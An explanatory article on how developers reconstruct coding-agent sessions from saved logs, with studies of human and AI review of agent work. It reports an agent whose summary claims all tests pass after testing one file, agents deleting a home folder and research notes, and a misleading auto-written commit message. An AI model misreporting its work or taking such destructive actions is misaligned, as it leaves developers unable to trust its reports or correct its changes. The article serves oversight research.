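Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that products mark any claim about an outcome if no action in the log verified it. This would catch the agent that only searched test files. It might not catch the one in the invented session, because call 11 is a real test run and a simple check would accept it. It would be safer for the harness to print the latest test command, its totals and its exit code beside the summary, since it already has this information. The developer could then see that "All tests pass"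 refers to 18 tests in one file.

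## Can a developer reconstruct a session from the saved log?

A developer who doubts the claim "All tests pass" can look up both test runs in the session log. The log shows much less clearly who approved a command or what a program did outside the project.

### What is in the files?

Claude Code saves each session as a JSONL file in a folder named after the project's path, under `~/.claude/projects/`. Each line of the file is a record with named fields. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, a record can be a message, a tool call or result, a request to the model, or other information about the session.

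In the invented session, call 8 would take up two records, roughly like these (with line breaks added and several fields left out):

```json
{"type": "assistant", "timestamp": "2026-11-20T10:04:12Z",
 "message": {"content": [{"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_08", "name": "Bash",
   "input": {"command": "pytest", "description": "Run all tests"}}]}}

{"type": "user", "timestamp": "2026-11-20T10:04:31Z",
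 "message": {"content": [{"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_08",
   "is_error": true, "content": "(earlier lines) 1 failed, 211 passed"}]}}
```

The layout follows the samples in *Message Types in Claude Code Transcripts*, a guide for a program that turns these logs into web pages. Each call's `id` matches the `tool_use_id` of its result, so a reader can pair them even if the agent requested several calls at once.

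The second record has the type `user`, although a test program produced the text, because Claude Code stores tool results under the same type as the developer's messages. Someone counting `user` records in this session would find about 13, but the developer gave only one instruction.

| Record type | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| `user` | The developer's messages, tool results, and summaries from compaction |
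| `assistant` | The model's text, tool calls and thinking |
| `system` | Events such as a compaction or a server error |
| `attachment` | Material that the harness adds for the model |

Anthropic warns that the format is internal and can change with any release, so scripts that read the files directly may break. Developers who want to read a session themselves can use the `/export` command, which saves the conversation as plain text.

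Codex CLI also writes one JSONL file per session, in dated folders under `~/.codex/sessions/`, according to *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026). In the example in *codex session file schema* (December 2025), an opening record contains the working folder, the Codex version, and the Git branch and commit. The commit identifies the code the agent started from. Tool calls and results follow as separate records.

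Codex doesn't save everything it sends to its interface. *feat(app-server): experimental flag to persist extended history*, a change from February 2026, explains that Codex had been leaving interface events for commands and file changes out of the saved log. The change added an option, off by default, to save them. Without it, the log still contains the model's calls and the results it received, so most of the information is still there in another form.

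The live output of a different command, `codex exec --json`, contains `file_change` events, but the saved files use other record types. Vaughan's tip to search the saved file for these events after an unexpected change is therefore risky. The search would probably find nothing, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the agent had changed no files.

Editor agents can use the same kind of log. Claude Code's VS Code extension, for example, stores sessions in the same JSONL format. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the documentation for an open-source log collector, includes measurements from 44 of the extension's sessions. A log may also contain the file the developer had open in the editor or the code they had selected. Codex records whether a session came from the terminal, VS Code or a JetBrains editor, according to Vaughan's *Session Management in Codex CLI* (2026).

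Copilot in VS Code is less convenient because its debug panel contains exact inputs and outputs only if the developer turned on a setting beforehand.

### Six questions about the invented session

In this table, "recorded" means the answer is in the log, and "inferred" means the developer has to work it out from other evidence. The last column assumes Copilot's cloud agent made the same 12 calls.

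| Question | Claude Code in the terminal | Claude Code in VS Code | Copilot cloud agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which files did the agent read? | Recorded for the four read calls, inferred for shell commands | The same | The same in the full record, but GitHub's page is abridged |
| Which commands ran, and how did they end? | Recorded, with output and an error flag | The same | Recorded, with output |
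| Which step changed each file? | Recorded for `src/dates.py`, inferred for the formatter's three files | The same | The same |
| Who or what approved each call? | Inferred | Inferred | Missing from the records that Richards and colleagues describe |
| What did a subagent do? | Recorded in a separate file | The same | Unclear, because GitHub's log collapses subagent activity |
| What changed outside the repository? | Inferred, and often missing | The same | Inferred, and often missing |

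The log contains the path of each file the agent read with a read call, plus a starting line and a limit if the agent asked for only part of the file. The commenter who couldn't tell which part of a file Claude was reading could find out from these entries. The two searches also returned matching lines from files the model never opened, so the model saw parts of slightly more files than the read calls list.

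The saved log contains all four shell commands, and the error flag distinguishes the failed test run from the successful one. The flag applies to the whole command line, so it wouldn't show a test failure in `pytest | tail -3`.

**Changed files.** Calls 7 and 9 each contain the old and new text of an edit. The formatter's changes appear in the log only because call 12 ran `git diff`. Without that diff, the developer could recover them by checking out the starting commit, applying the first two edits and running `black src` again.

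A developer can recover lost work by replaying a log like this. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes a developer who lost both files and Git history, rebuilt the files from the log, and then replayed the logged Git commands in order. Replay is less reliable for commands whose results depend on the date, the network or a database.

Claude Code's log is weakest on approvals. Apache SkyWalking lists only two kinds of evidence for permissions, the text of a denial and records of the permission mode. The developer has to infer how `black src` was approved from the permission mode and the current rules, which may have changed since.

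Timestamps sometimes help identify a wait for approval. If a formatter that normally takes a second returns its result after five minutes, the developer was probably away when the approval prompt appeared. Vaughan says the Codex log includes approval decisions, but none of the record types listed in the same post is for approvals.

**Subagents.** The invented session has no subagent, but if one had made the searches and reads in calls 1 to 6, the main log would contain a single call and the subagent's final response. The six calls would be in another file, in a folder called `subagents`. Pearce reports in *Inside the subagent trace file* that a small companion file contains the identifier of the call that started the subagent, so the developer can connect the two logs.

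The developer still has to find the right folder. On the machine that Apache SkyWalking examined, the top level of the `subagents` folders held only 107 of 2,910 subagent files. Most of the others were one level down, in folders for workflows (scripted runs that use several agents). A viewer that reads only the top level would miss 96% of the files without showing an error.

The log can miss a command's effects outside the repository, because it contains only the command and its printed output. Even the code formatter `black` keeps a cache in the user's home folder and doesn't mention it in its normal output.

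If the agent wrote or read a script such as `clean_up.py` during the session, the log may at least contain its code. Claude Code can give the agent a temporary folder outside the project, called the scratchpad, where it can write helper scripts without a permission prompt. Anthropic says the operating system may clear that folder at a restart, but a script that the agent wrote with its file tool remains in the log. The developer can then read the code to see what the script was meant to do, but can't always tell what happened when it ran.

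### Where can a reader go wrong?

Claude Code's log may hold two versions of a long command output. Apache SkyWalking found that the text in a tool result can be shorter than the copy stored in a neighbouring field of the same record. A developer who can't find the name of a failing test in the tool result can therefore check the other field. Claude Code also saves some overflow in separate files, in a folder called `tool-results`.

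The saved events in Codex's optional fuller history keep at most 10,000 bytes of each command's output, according to *Agent IDE*. The same default limit applied to output sent to the model.

The messages that a resumed Claude Code session no longer shows after a compaction remain in the saved log, above a record called `compact_boundary`. *claude code session continuation* (Claude, 2026), a post that Anthropic's model wrote at a developer's request, describes one session with five such boundaries over 21 hours.

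The record after the boundary has type `user` but contains the model's summary. The `isCompactSummary` flag marks it as a summary. A reader who misses the flag could mistake the summary for the developer's instructions. The summary might list tests as passed when the original result earlier in the log shows that they didn't pass. *Codex (OpenAI) Session Files Structure* describes a similar `compacted` record in Codex.

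A task may also be spread over several files. In February 2026, Claude's post described sessions that continued in a new file, which began with records copied from the old one. Apache SkyWalking found that in later versions, resuming a session adds to the same file, and one log had a gap of 659 hours in the middle. The `/clear` command still starts a new session in a new file, so if the developer cleared the conversation between the date fix and the formatter, the second log would have no pointer to the first.

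The opposite can happen too. If a developer resumes one session in two terminals, Claude Code mixes the messages from both into one file.

Rewinding leaves extra material in the log. If a developer sends a request, dislikes the result and uses `/rewind` to go back to the point before the request, it disappears from the conversation. Anthropic notes, however, that the saved transcript is longer than what is on screen, so a reader who applies every edit in the log would reconstruct code that no longer exists.

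To reconstruct a session correctly, the reader has to follow the links between records. Each record normally contains the identifier of the one before it, so an abandoned part of the conversation forms a side branch. Following the links by hand is tedious, but a program can do it easily. The abandoned branch is worth keeping because it may contain the failed attempt that explains the developer's next request.

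A developer can learn much less from the log about the agent's reasons. Claude Code's log has records for the model's thinking, but Apache SkyWalking found that the text in them is usually empty. Codex saves summaries of the reasoning. In the invented session, neither log would necessarily show why the agent tested only one file at call 11. It may have done so to save time or because it assumed that the formatter couldn't break anything.

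Since at least version 2.1.259, most session logs from the VS Code extension have also included the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model. A developer can use it to rule out some explanations for the model's behavior, such as an instruction to run only the smallest relevant test.

The most serious obstacle to reconstructing a session is that its log may no longer exist. Claude Code deletes session logs after 30 days by default. Apache SkyWalking found 345 sessions in one machine's prompt history, and 330 of them no longer had a log. In 12 of 41 session folders, the main log was missing but the subagents' logs remained, so a developer could read what the subagents did but not what the main agent asked for.

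Willison (2025), a software developer who had 379 MB of these logs, called deleting them after 30 days a "nasty default behavior" and recommended setting `cleanupPeriodDays` to 99999, which keeps them for about 274 years. Keeping logs that long helps developers investigate old problems, but the logs are plain text and contain whatever passed through a tool. If the agent read `.env`, any passwords in that file are also in the log. Keeping logs for a few months is probably a better compromise for most people.

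Vaughan mentions a May 2026 bug report about Codex session files that had disappeared, although Codex still listed the sessions.

### Tools for reading the logs

Few people want to read JSONL in a text editor, so developers have written their own viewers. The simplest ones turn a log into web pages. *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code* (Willison, 2025) describes one such tool, `claude-code-transcripts`, released in December 2025. It creates an index page and a series of pages with the full details, and can publish them online so a colleague can read them without installing anything.

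Willison wanted to keep a record of the reasons behind a project. Those used to go into issues and comments, but more and more of them were in conversations with Claude. Willison's commits for the tool link to the conversations that produced them, and Copilot's cloud agent now adds similar links automatically.

The tool can fetch sessions from Claude Code's cloud version too, but only through a private interface that Willison worked out with Codex's help. Anthropic could change that interface at any time.

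`claude-devtools` grew out of the dispute over hidden file names. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) reports that the tool's developer wanted more detail than the normal display gave, without all the text of verbose mode. The program reads the local logs while Claude Code is running and rebuilds the file reads, searches and edits, with diffs and a view of what each subagent did. It can do this because Anthropic had removed the names from the screen but not from the logs.

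Both tools make individual steps easier to read, but a session with 1,438 calls is still very long. Agent ATO, a research prototype from September 2026, draws the whole session as a row of small rectangles. Kawamoto, Higo and Kula (2026) built it for Pi, an open-source agent. Each rectangle is one response from the model together with its tool calls. Four more rows highlight the steps for finding files, reading, writing and executing. Clicking a rectangle opens the logged output.

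Kawamoto and colleagues ran the agent ten times on the same bug in Immich, a photo application, and compared two runs that took a similar approach. In one run the agent repeatedly ran tests after its edits, while in the other it made several edits and never tested them. A reader can see this difference from the colours, though the final code might look equally good in both runs.

The invented session would be a harder case. The rows would show an edit at call 9 and a test run at call 11, as if the agent had checked its work properly. A developer would have to read the label on the rectangle to see that the agent tested only one file. The formatter run could also be misleading, because Agent ATO sorts commands by simple rules and might classify `black src` as execution even though it rewrote three files.

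Kawamoto and colleagues haven't tested whether the timeline saves developers effort compared with reading the raw log, or whether its labels are accurate. Their evidence so far is a handful of runs they selected from two tasks. Still, the idea seems promising, because a missing test run is easier to notice in a picture than in a list.

Some programs use the log to recover files instead of displaying steps. In *Show HN*, rikk3rt describes losing research notes when Claude Code deleted folders through a symlink (a link that makes a folder appear in a second place). The backup hadn't run for a month, but the log still contained text that Claude had read or written, so rikk3rt wrote a program to extract the files from it. Such a program can't restore a file whose contents never appeared in a tool call or its output.

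### How did 876 files disappear from a repository?

A developer can most easily find out what went wrong from a log when the harmful step is itself a tool call. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's diagnosis after Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. The log contained the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, in which `~/` is the user's entire home folder.

The case in *claude code ate my repo* was much less obvious. The post is undated but can't be older than 2025, when Claude Code came out. Its author noticed that Git had stopped tracking almost the whole project. A commit at 03:33 that morning, with the message "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files", had removed 876 files from the repository but left them on disk.

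The commit looked like a deliberate clean-up by the agent. The developer asked Claude to investigate, and Claude read the Git history and then its own session logs. The commit came from a session about adding a connection feature to an audio transcription tool. Nobody had mentioned deleting files or run `git rm`, the usual command for removing files from a repository.

The cause was a combination of the developer's own scripts and a damaged file. Git keeps a list of what the next commit will contain, called the index. Ten Claude Code sessions were working in the same folder and sharing one index, which became corrupted shortly before the commit. Three hooks then did the rest:

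1. After Claude edited a file, the first hook ran `git add`. Git found no usable index and created a new one containing only that file.
2. When the session stopped, the second hook committed the index. Git treated every file missing from it as deleted.
3. The third hook had a model write the commit message from the diff. The diff showed hundreds of deletions, so the model described a clean-up.

The logs showed that neither the developer nor the agent had asked for the deletion in that session, so telling Claude not to delete files would not have helped. The commit message alone would have misled the developer.

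It is unclear how the index became corrupted. The post attributes it to two sessions running Git commands at the same moment. That inference is plausible because it fits the timing and the way Git replaces the index file, but the post doesn't identify the two commands. Claude was also investigating its own work, although the developer could check the main findings by looking at the commit and searching the log for `git rm`.

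The developer restored everything from the previous commit and added a check that blocks an automatic commit if it would delete more than ten files and the deletions outnumber the additions. The developer also planned to give each session its own worktree, with a separate index, so that one session couldn't damage the index another was about to commit.

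## Do developers read session logs, and does reading them help?

Most of the developers researchers have interviewed or watched at work check the result and only glance at the steps behind it. The developer whose repository lost 876 files had an obvious reason to open the session logs, but developers have no such reason when a session ends with "All tests pass."

### What do developers check instead of the log?

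*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers, each about an hour long, in July and August 2025. All but one of the developers used agents several times a week at work. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and the few who looked at its log of actions skimmed it. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as a run that took unusually long. They talked most about checking the work afterwards, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts for doing so. The last column applies each shortcut to the invented session.

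| Shortcut | What the developer relies on | In the invented session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan describes what the agent did | A plan agreed before the work | The plan probably wouldn't mention the formatter |
| Passing tests mean the code is correct | Test results | "18 passed" looks reassuring |
| A quick look reveals problems | The agent's explanations, its summary and parts of the code | `black src` is easy to miss, and the summary is wrong |
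| The agent can be trusted with unfamiliar material | The agent's judgement | Someone new to date parsing accepts `day_first=True` |

One participant judged the work by the plan and said of the steps, "I don't care what it does in between." Another read and approved every line of code, because colleagues make decisions that depend on that participant knowing exactly how the code works. Even a developer who reads every line wouldn't see the failed test run in call 8, because it isn't in the diff.

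The participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, which left little to monitor. Developers who hand over several hours of work may behave differently. Interviews also only capture what people say they do.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines use Cline, an agent that runs inside VS Code. Each engineer asked it for a script that finds an Excel file with a "dashboard" sheet and copies its data into a new workbook. Three of the four read Cline's plan carefully. Once Cline began to write and run code, two looked away from the laptop until Cline had results or a question. Another responded to the results with the remark that became the paper's title.

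Afterwards, without access to the editor, none of the four participants could say how many functions the script had, and only two could explain what the first function did. Not knowing the number of functions matters little, but a developer who can't explain the first one has probably not reviewed the code. The study covered only four people and one small task, whose result they could check by opening a spreadsheet, so it illustrates this behaviour but can't show how common it is.

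Waiting seems to be a normal part of working with coding agents. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working on their own projects, most of them with Claude Code or Codex. They started from an older model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, which includes monitoring but not waiting. Their model for coding agents makes waiting a separate stage between monitoring and review.

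Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, including two product managers and two designers. Most reviewed the agent's steps after it finished, and some followed along when a task was risky or unclear. They distrusted the agent's summaries and preferred records of its actions. Their distrust is reasonable, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that final summaries leave out a lot.

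By contrast, participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study relied heavily on plans and summaries. The two findings are compatible, because a developer can distrust a summary and still read only that when the alternative is reading several hundred tool calls.

### Can people find an agent's mistakes by reading its steps?

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Their agent, Magentic-UI, mainly uses a web browser and isn't a coding agent. But like Claude Code's, its display has a plan, a list of actions, and groups of actions that collapse to a summary. It also includes screenshots.

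In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. Adding a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, collecting tuna recipes in 5 of 10, and comparing aquarium ticket prices in 10 of 12. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

Reading the log can mislead people. In one of the pizza orders, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

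Participants also found the display wordy and repetitive. For the next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter versions by hand:

- a flowchart of the main actions
- a written explanation of the answer, with links to screenshots
- a checklist of the task's requirements, plus a list of assumptions the agent had made

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the checklist. Each version was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a box labelled "look up the price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

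The last study combined the checklist with the full list of steps and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the published averages:

| | Original display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
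| Correct answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.92% to 77.08%, which is only two more correct judgements out of 48. The gain came from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers. They caught the same number of wrong answers as before, but faster.

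The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, participants felt much less sure when they had accepted a wrong answer, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new display, they were about as confident in wrong answers as in correct ones. The estimated effect on confidence in wrong answers is 0.85 standard deviations, but the study is too small to measure it well (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88).

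The green ticks on the checklist are a likely cause. They showed what the agent had recorded, so if it wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a tick. Antigravity's task lists carry the same risk.

Two experiments with coding agents found clearer benefits. Yan and colleagues' VibeTrace draws OpenCode's log as cards with a symbol for each action. Twenty participants each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real sessions, five with OpenCode's normal terminal display and five with VibeTrace. They answered 76% correctly with the terminal and 95% with VibeTrace, and their average time per question fell from 99.7 to 44.0 seconds.

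That is a large gain, but the task was easier than a real review. Participants knew from each question what to look for, and the answer was in a short excerpt. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, participants had to work out whether anything was wrong. Yan and colleagues also wrote the questions to test their own tool.

*AgentStepper* (2026) describes a debugger for people who build coding agents. The debugger adds a one-sentence summary to each event in a session and shows the diff after each step. In a test with 12 students and doctoral candidates, half used the debugger and half read ordinary log files. The groups understood a sample session about equally well, with median scores of 67% and 64%. When they looked for bugs in the agent program itself, the debugger group succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the other group in 2 of 12.

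In one of those bugs, the agent tried to change a file, and the tool returned a success message without changing anything. Someone reading the log would see the message and move on, but the debugger's diff showed that the file was still the same. So part of the benefit came from information that was very hard to get from the log files, not only from a better layout.

### What does an AI reviewer gain from the log?

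Luo and colleagues tested how much the session log helps an AI reviewer, a second agent that examines a change and comments on faults. Unlike a person, an AI reviewer can read a long log without getting bored.

The study used 113 programming tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark that has a hidden reference solution for each task. Three coding agents, running on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each attempted every task, which produced 339 changes with their logs. A model then compared each change with the reference solution and wrote a total of 882 comments about the faults it found. These *reference comments* served as the answer key.

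The reviewers ran in Codex CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI, both with GPT-5.6 Sol. Three sets of code and two review programs give six configurations. For each one, Luo and colleagues calculated *recall*, the share of reference comments that the reviewer also raised:

R = (C₁ + … + C₁₁₃) / (G₁ + … + G₁₁₃)

Gᵢ is the number of reference comments for task i, and Cᵢ is the number of those that at least one of the reviewer's comments matched. For example, reviewers in Codex CLI given only the diff for GPT-5.5's code matched 99 of 355 reference comments, a recall of 27.89%.

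Every reviewer could inspect the diff and the project's code. Luo and colleagues varied what else it received and how it used the material:

| Material from the log | Average recall | Recall for comments that explain a failed task | Median time per review | Median cost per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (diff only) | 23.03% | 22.90% | 1.9–2.4 minutes | $0.36–0.56 |
| The whole log | 25.87% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
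| Only the developer's and the agent's messages | 29.03% | 30.81% | 1.9–2.9 minutes | $0.45–0.60 |
| The whole log, from which the reviewer first selects useful evidence | 27.83% | 31.65% | 2.2–3.4 minutes | $0.60–0.91 |
| The whole log, from which the reviewer first builds a map of questions linked to evidence | 30.35% | 40.40% | 3.2–7.1 minutes | $1.13–2.06 |
| The whole log, but only after the reviewer has examined the code | 27.08% | 32.49% | 2.6–4.1 minutes | $0.71–1.06 |

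Among the options that included the log, providing all of it helped least. The reviewers' requests to read the log returned only about 10% of its text, so most of it could not have helped.

The benefit also depended on who wrote the code:

| Code written by | Review program | Diff only | Whole log | Messages | Map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 27.89% | 31.55% | 36.06% | 36.34% |
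| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 16.22% | 15.14% | 16.76% | 18.92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Codex CLI | 26.90% | 28.95% | 30.41% | 36.26% |
| GPT-5.5 | Copilot CLI | 26.76% | 33.52% | 37.46% | 38.31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Copilot CLI | 16.76% | 16.22% | 21.62% | 18.38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Copilot CLI | 23.68% | 29.82% | 31.87% | 33.92% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol's code, which had the fewest reference comments, the whole log lowered recall in both programs, from 30 matched comments to 28 in one and from 31 to 30 in the other. Differences this small could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the whole log made no clear difference.

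The map's lead over the messages is uncertain too. When Luo and colleagues ran one configuration three times, the two methods tied at an average of 36.71%, while the diff alone stayed at 27.14%. The map had a larger advantage on comments that explain why a change failed its task, but the whole dataset contained only 51 of those.

The map is also much more expensive. Based on median costs, each additional matched comment costs roughly $5 with the map and about 40 cents with the messages. A team might pay for the map on a change to a payment system and use the messages for everything else.

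### From a failed test in the log to a bug

One review of a change to FastAPI, a Python library for building web services, shows how the map works. FastAPI groups web addresses into *routers*, and one router can include another. The coding agent had to add a setting that controls whether a service automatically answers OPTIONS requests, which programs send to find out what an address supports. The setting can be on, off or unspecified. If it is unspecified for an inner router, the outer router's setting should apply.

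1. While the agent was working, one of its tests failed. The service returned the error 405, "Method Not Allowed", where the test expected success. The agent corrected the rule about which setting takes priority, and all 11 tests in that group then passed.
2. Before looking at the code, the reviewer built its map from the log. One entry cited this correction and asked whether the rule still worked when routers include each other several levels deep. It named the function to examine and proposed a test.
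3. The reviewer ran a simpler version of that test. It placed one router inside another, placed both inside a third, and turned the setting on only at the outermost level. The service should have answered the request, but it returned 405.
4. The code explained the failure. The first time one router included another, the code stored "unspecified" as "off". At the next level, it treated "off" as a deliberate choice and ignored the outer router's "on".

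A person skimming this log would probably have found "11 passed" reassuring. The reviewer used the earlier failure as a clue to where the code might be fragile, but had to run a test to show that there was a bug.

A single message can lead a reviewer to a bug. In another task, the coding agent wrote that its new data-conversion code would still follow developers' custom rules. The reviewer set up such a rule and found that the new code ignored it. Agents often state their assumptions, which may be why the messages alone did almost as well as the map.

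### How many of the comments are right?

Recall doesn't count false alarms. A reviewer could reach 100% by complaining about everything, and a developer would have to read all of it.

In Luo and colleagues' data, reviewers given the messages or the map didn't raise recall simply by commenting more. Across the six configurations, reviewers with only the diff wrote 1,945 comments and matched 428 reference comments. Those with the messages wrote 1,890 and matched 545, and those with the map wrote 1,994 and matched 574. But nobody checked whether the unmatched comments were correct. Luo and colleagues mention a study of another AI reviewer in which developers rejected 56.3% of its comments, though some of the rejected comments were probably correct but unwanted.

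The experiment has other limits:

- **The answer key is synthetic.** Luo and colleagues tested their method on 100 pull requests written and reviewed by people, where it recovered about 81% of the human comments. In that test, the model compared a first version with the version the project finally merged. In the main experiment, it compared the agent's code with an independent solution, so some differences may be design choices and not faults.
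- **One model has three jobs.** GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the answer key, reviewed the code and decided which comments matched. It may favour faults of the kind it tends to notice.
- **The diff-only reviewers didn't have the task description.** The log begins with the developer's request, so some of the benefit may come from knowing what the developer wanted. A fairer comparison would have given the request to everyone.
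- **The log can distract as well as help.** In every configuration, reviewers with only the diff found some faults that reviewers with the map missed. For GPT-5.5's code in Codex CLI, there were 28 of these, against 58 that only the map reviewers found.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, did count false alarms. They had six older or smaller models accept or reject changes written by GPT-5.4. No model struck its best balance between catching faults and accepting good code when it had the whole log.

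GPT-4.1 rejected far more changes when it was given a structured summary of the changed code, the requirements and possible gaps. With the summary, it rejected 10 of 11 faulty changes (91%), but also 18 of 21 acceptable ones (86%). A rejected change was therefore hardly more likely to be faulty than one picked at random.

Most faults in Guo and colleagues' data were omissions, which are hard to find in a record of what the agent did. In one example, the agent had to make Django, a web framework, reject values other than true and false. It added a sensible-looking check and a test, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so 1 still got through. If the agent never tested 1, the log has no failed test to reveal the fault.

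When Guo and colleagues added the results of the benchmark's official tests, five of the six models caught more faults and rejected fewer good changes than with the structured summary. This is a best case, because the same tests determine which changes count as correct. With automatic checks that a team could use in practice, including newly generated tests, the review process caught 76% of the faults but still rejected 66% of the good changes.

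Luo and colleagues' reviewers could explore the project and run code, while Guo and colleagues' reviewers could only read what they received. That difference may matter more than how either team arranged the log. Suspicions raised by a log are useful when reviewers can test them, but otherwise they mostly lead to false alarms.

### What should a reader see first?

People and AI reviewers both leave most of a log unread, and both usually do better with a selection from it. Models can also benefit from a fairly mechanical rearrangement of the log. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 real SWE-chat sessions, each cut off before the developer gave feedback on a decision the agent had made. The models tried to identify the decision that needed checking.

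In one version of the test, Sun and colleagues used a program to group the agent's actions and replies under the requests they belonged to, with references to the original text. Seven of the eight models identified the decision better with this version than with the original log, and one did slightly worse. The gains were tiny to moderate. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.378 to 0.480, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rose only from 0.480 to 0.493. The program contains no language model, so a coding product could group its logs this way without relying on the agent's account of its work.

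The content of a short version matters as well as its length. Of the three short versions, a flowchart of the agent's steps gave people the worst results, while a list of questions linked to evidence gave AI reviewers the best. The flowchart presents the process as settled, whereas the questions direct the reader to possible problems.

For the invented session, a useful entry would be "Do all 212 tests still pass after the formatter ran?", with links to calls 8, 10 and 11. The developer could answer it by running one command.

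None of the human studies tested such questions, so their benefit for developers remains a reasonable guess. The best order is also unclear. AI reviewers that examined the code before the log did worse on average than those that started with a map, but the two methods also differed in other ways. People might benefit more from seeing the code first, because seeing a plausible process led participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study to accept wrong answers.

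The success of the messages is the result product designers should be most careful about applying to people. An AI reviewer that reads "custom rules will still work" can write a test for it within a couple of minutes, but a developer may believe it without checking, as the participant with the pizza order did. A display that kept the messages and hid the tool results would resemble Luo and colleagues' second-best method, but it would remove the evidence a person needs to doubt the agent.

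The numbers from these studies can't be combined into one estimate because each study measured something different. Yan and colleagues measured how well people understood excerpts, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues how well people judged answers from web searches, and Luo and colleagues how many known faults a model found. The missing experiment would compare developers reviewing the same agent-written changes with only the diff and with a well-organised log as well. It would count the faults they found, the false alarms they raised and the minutes they spent.
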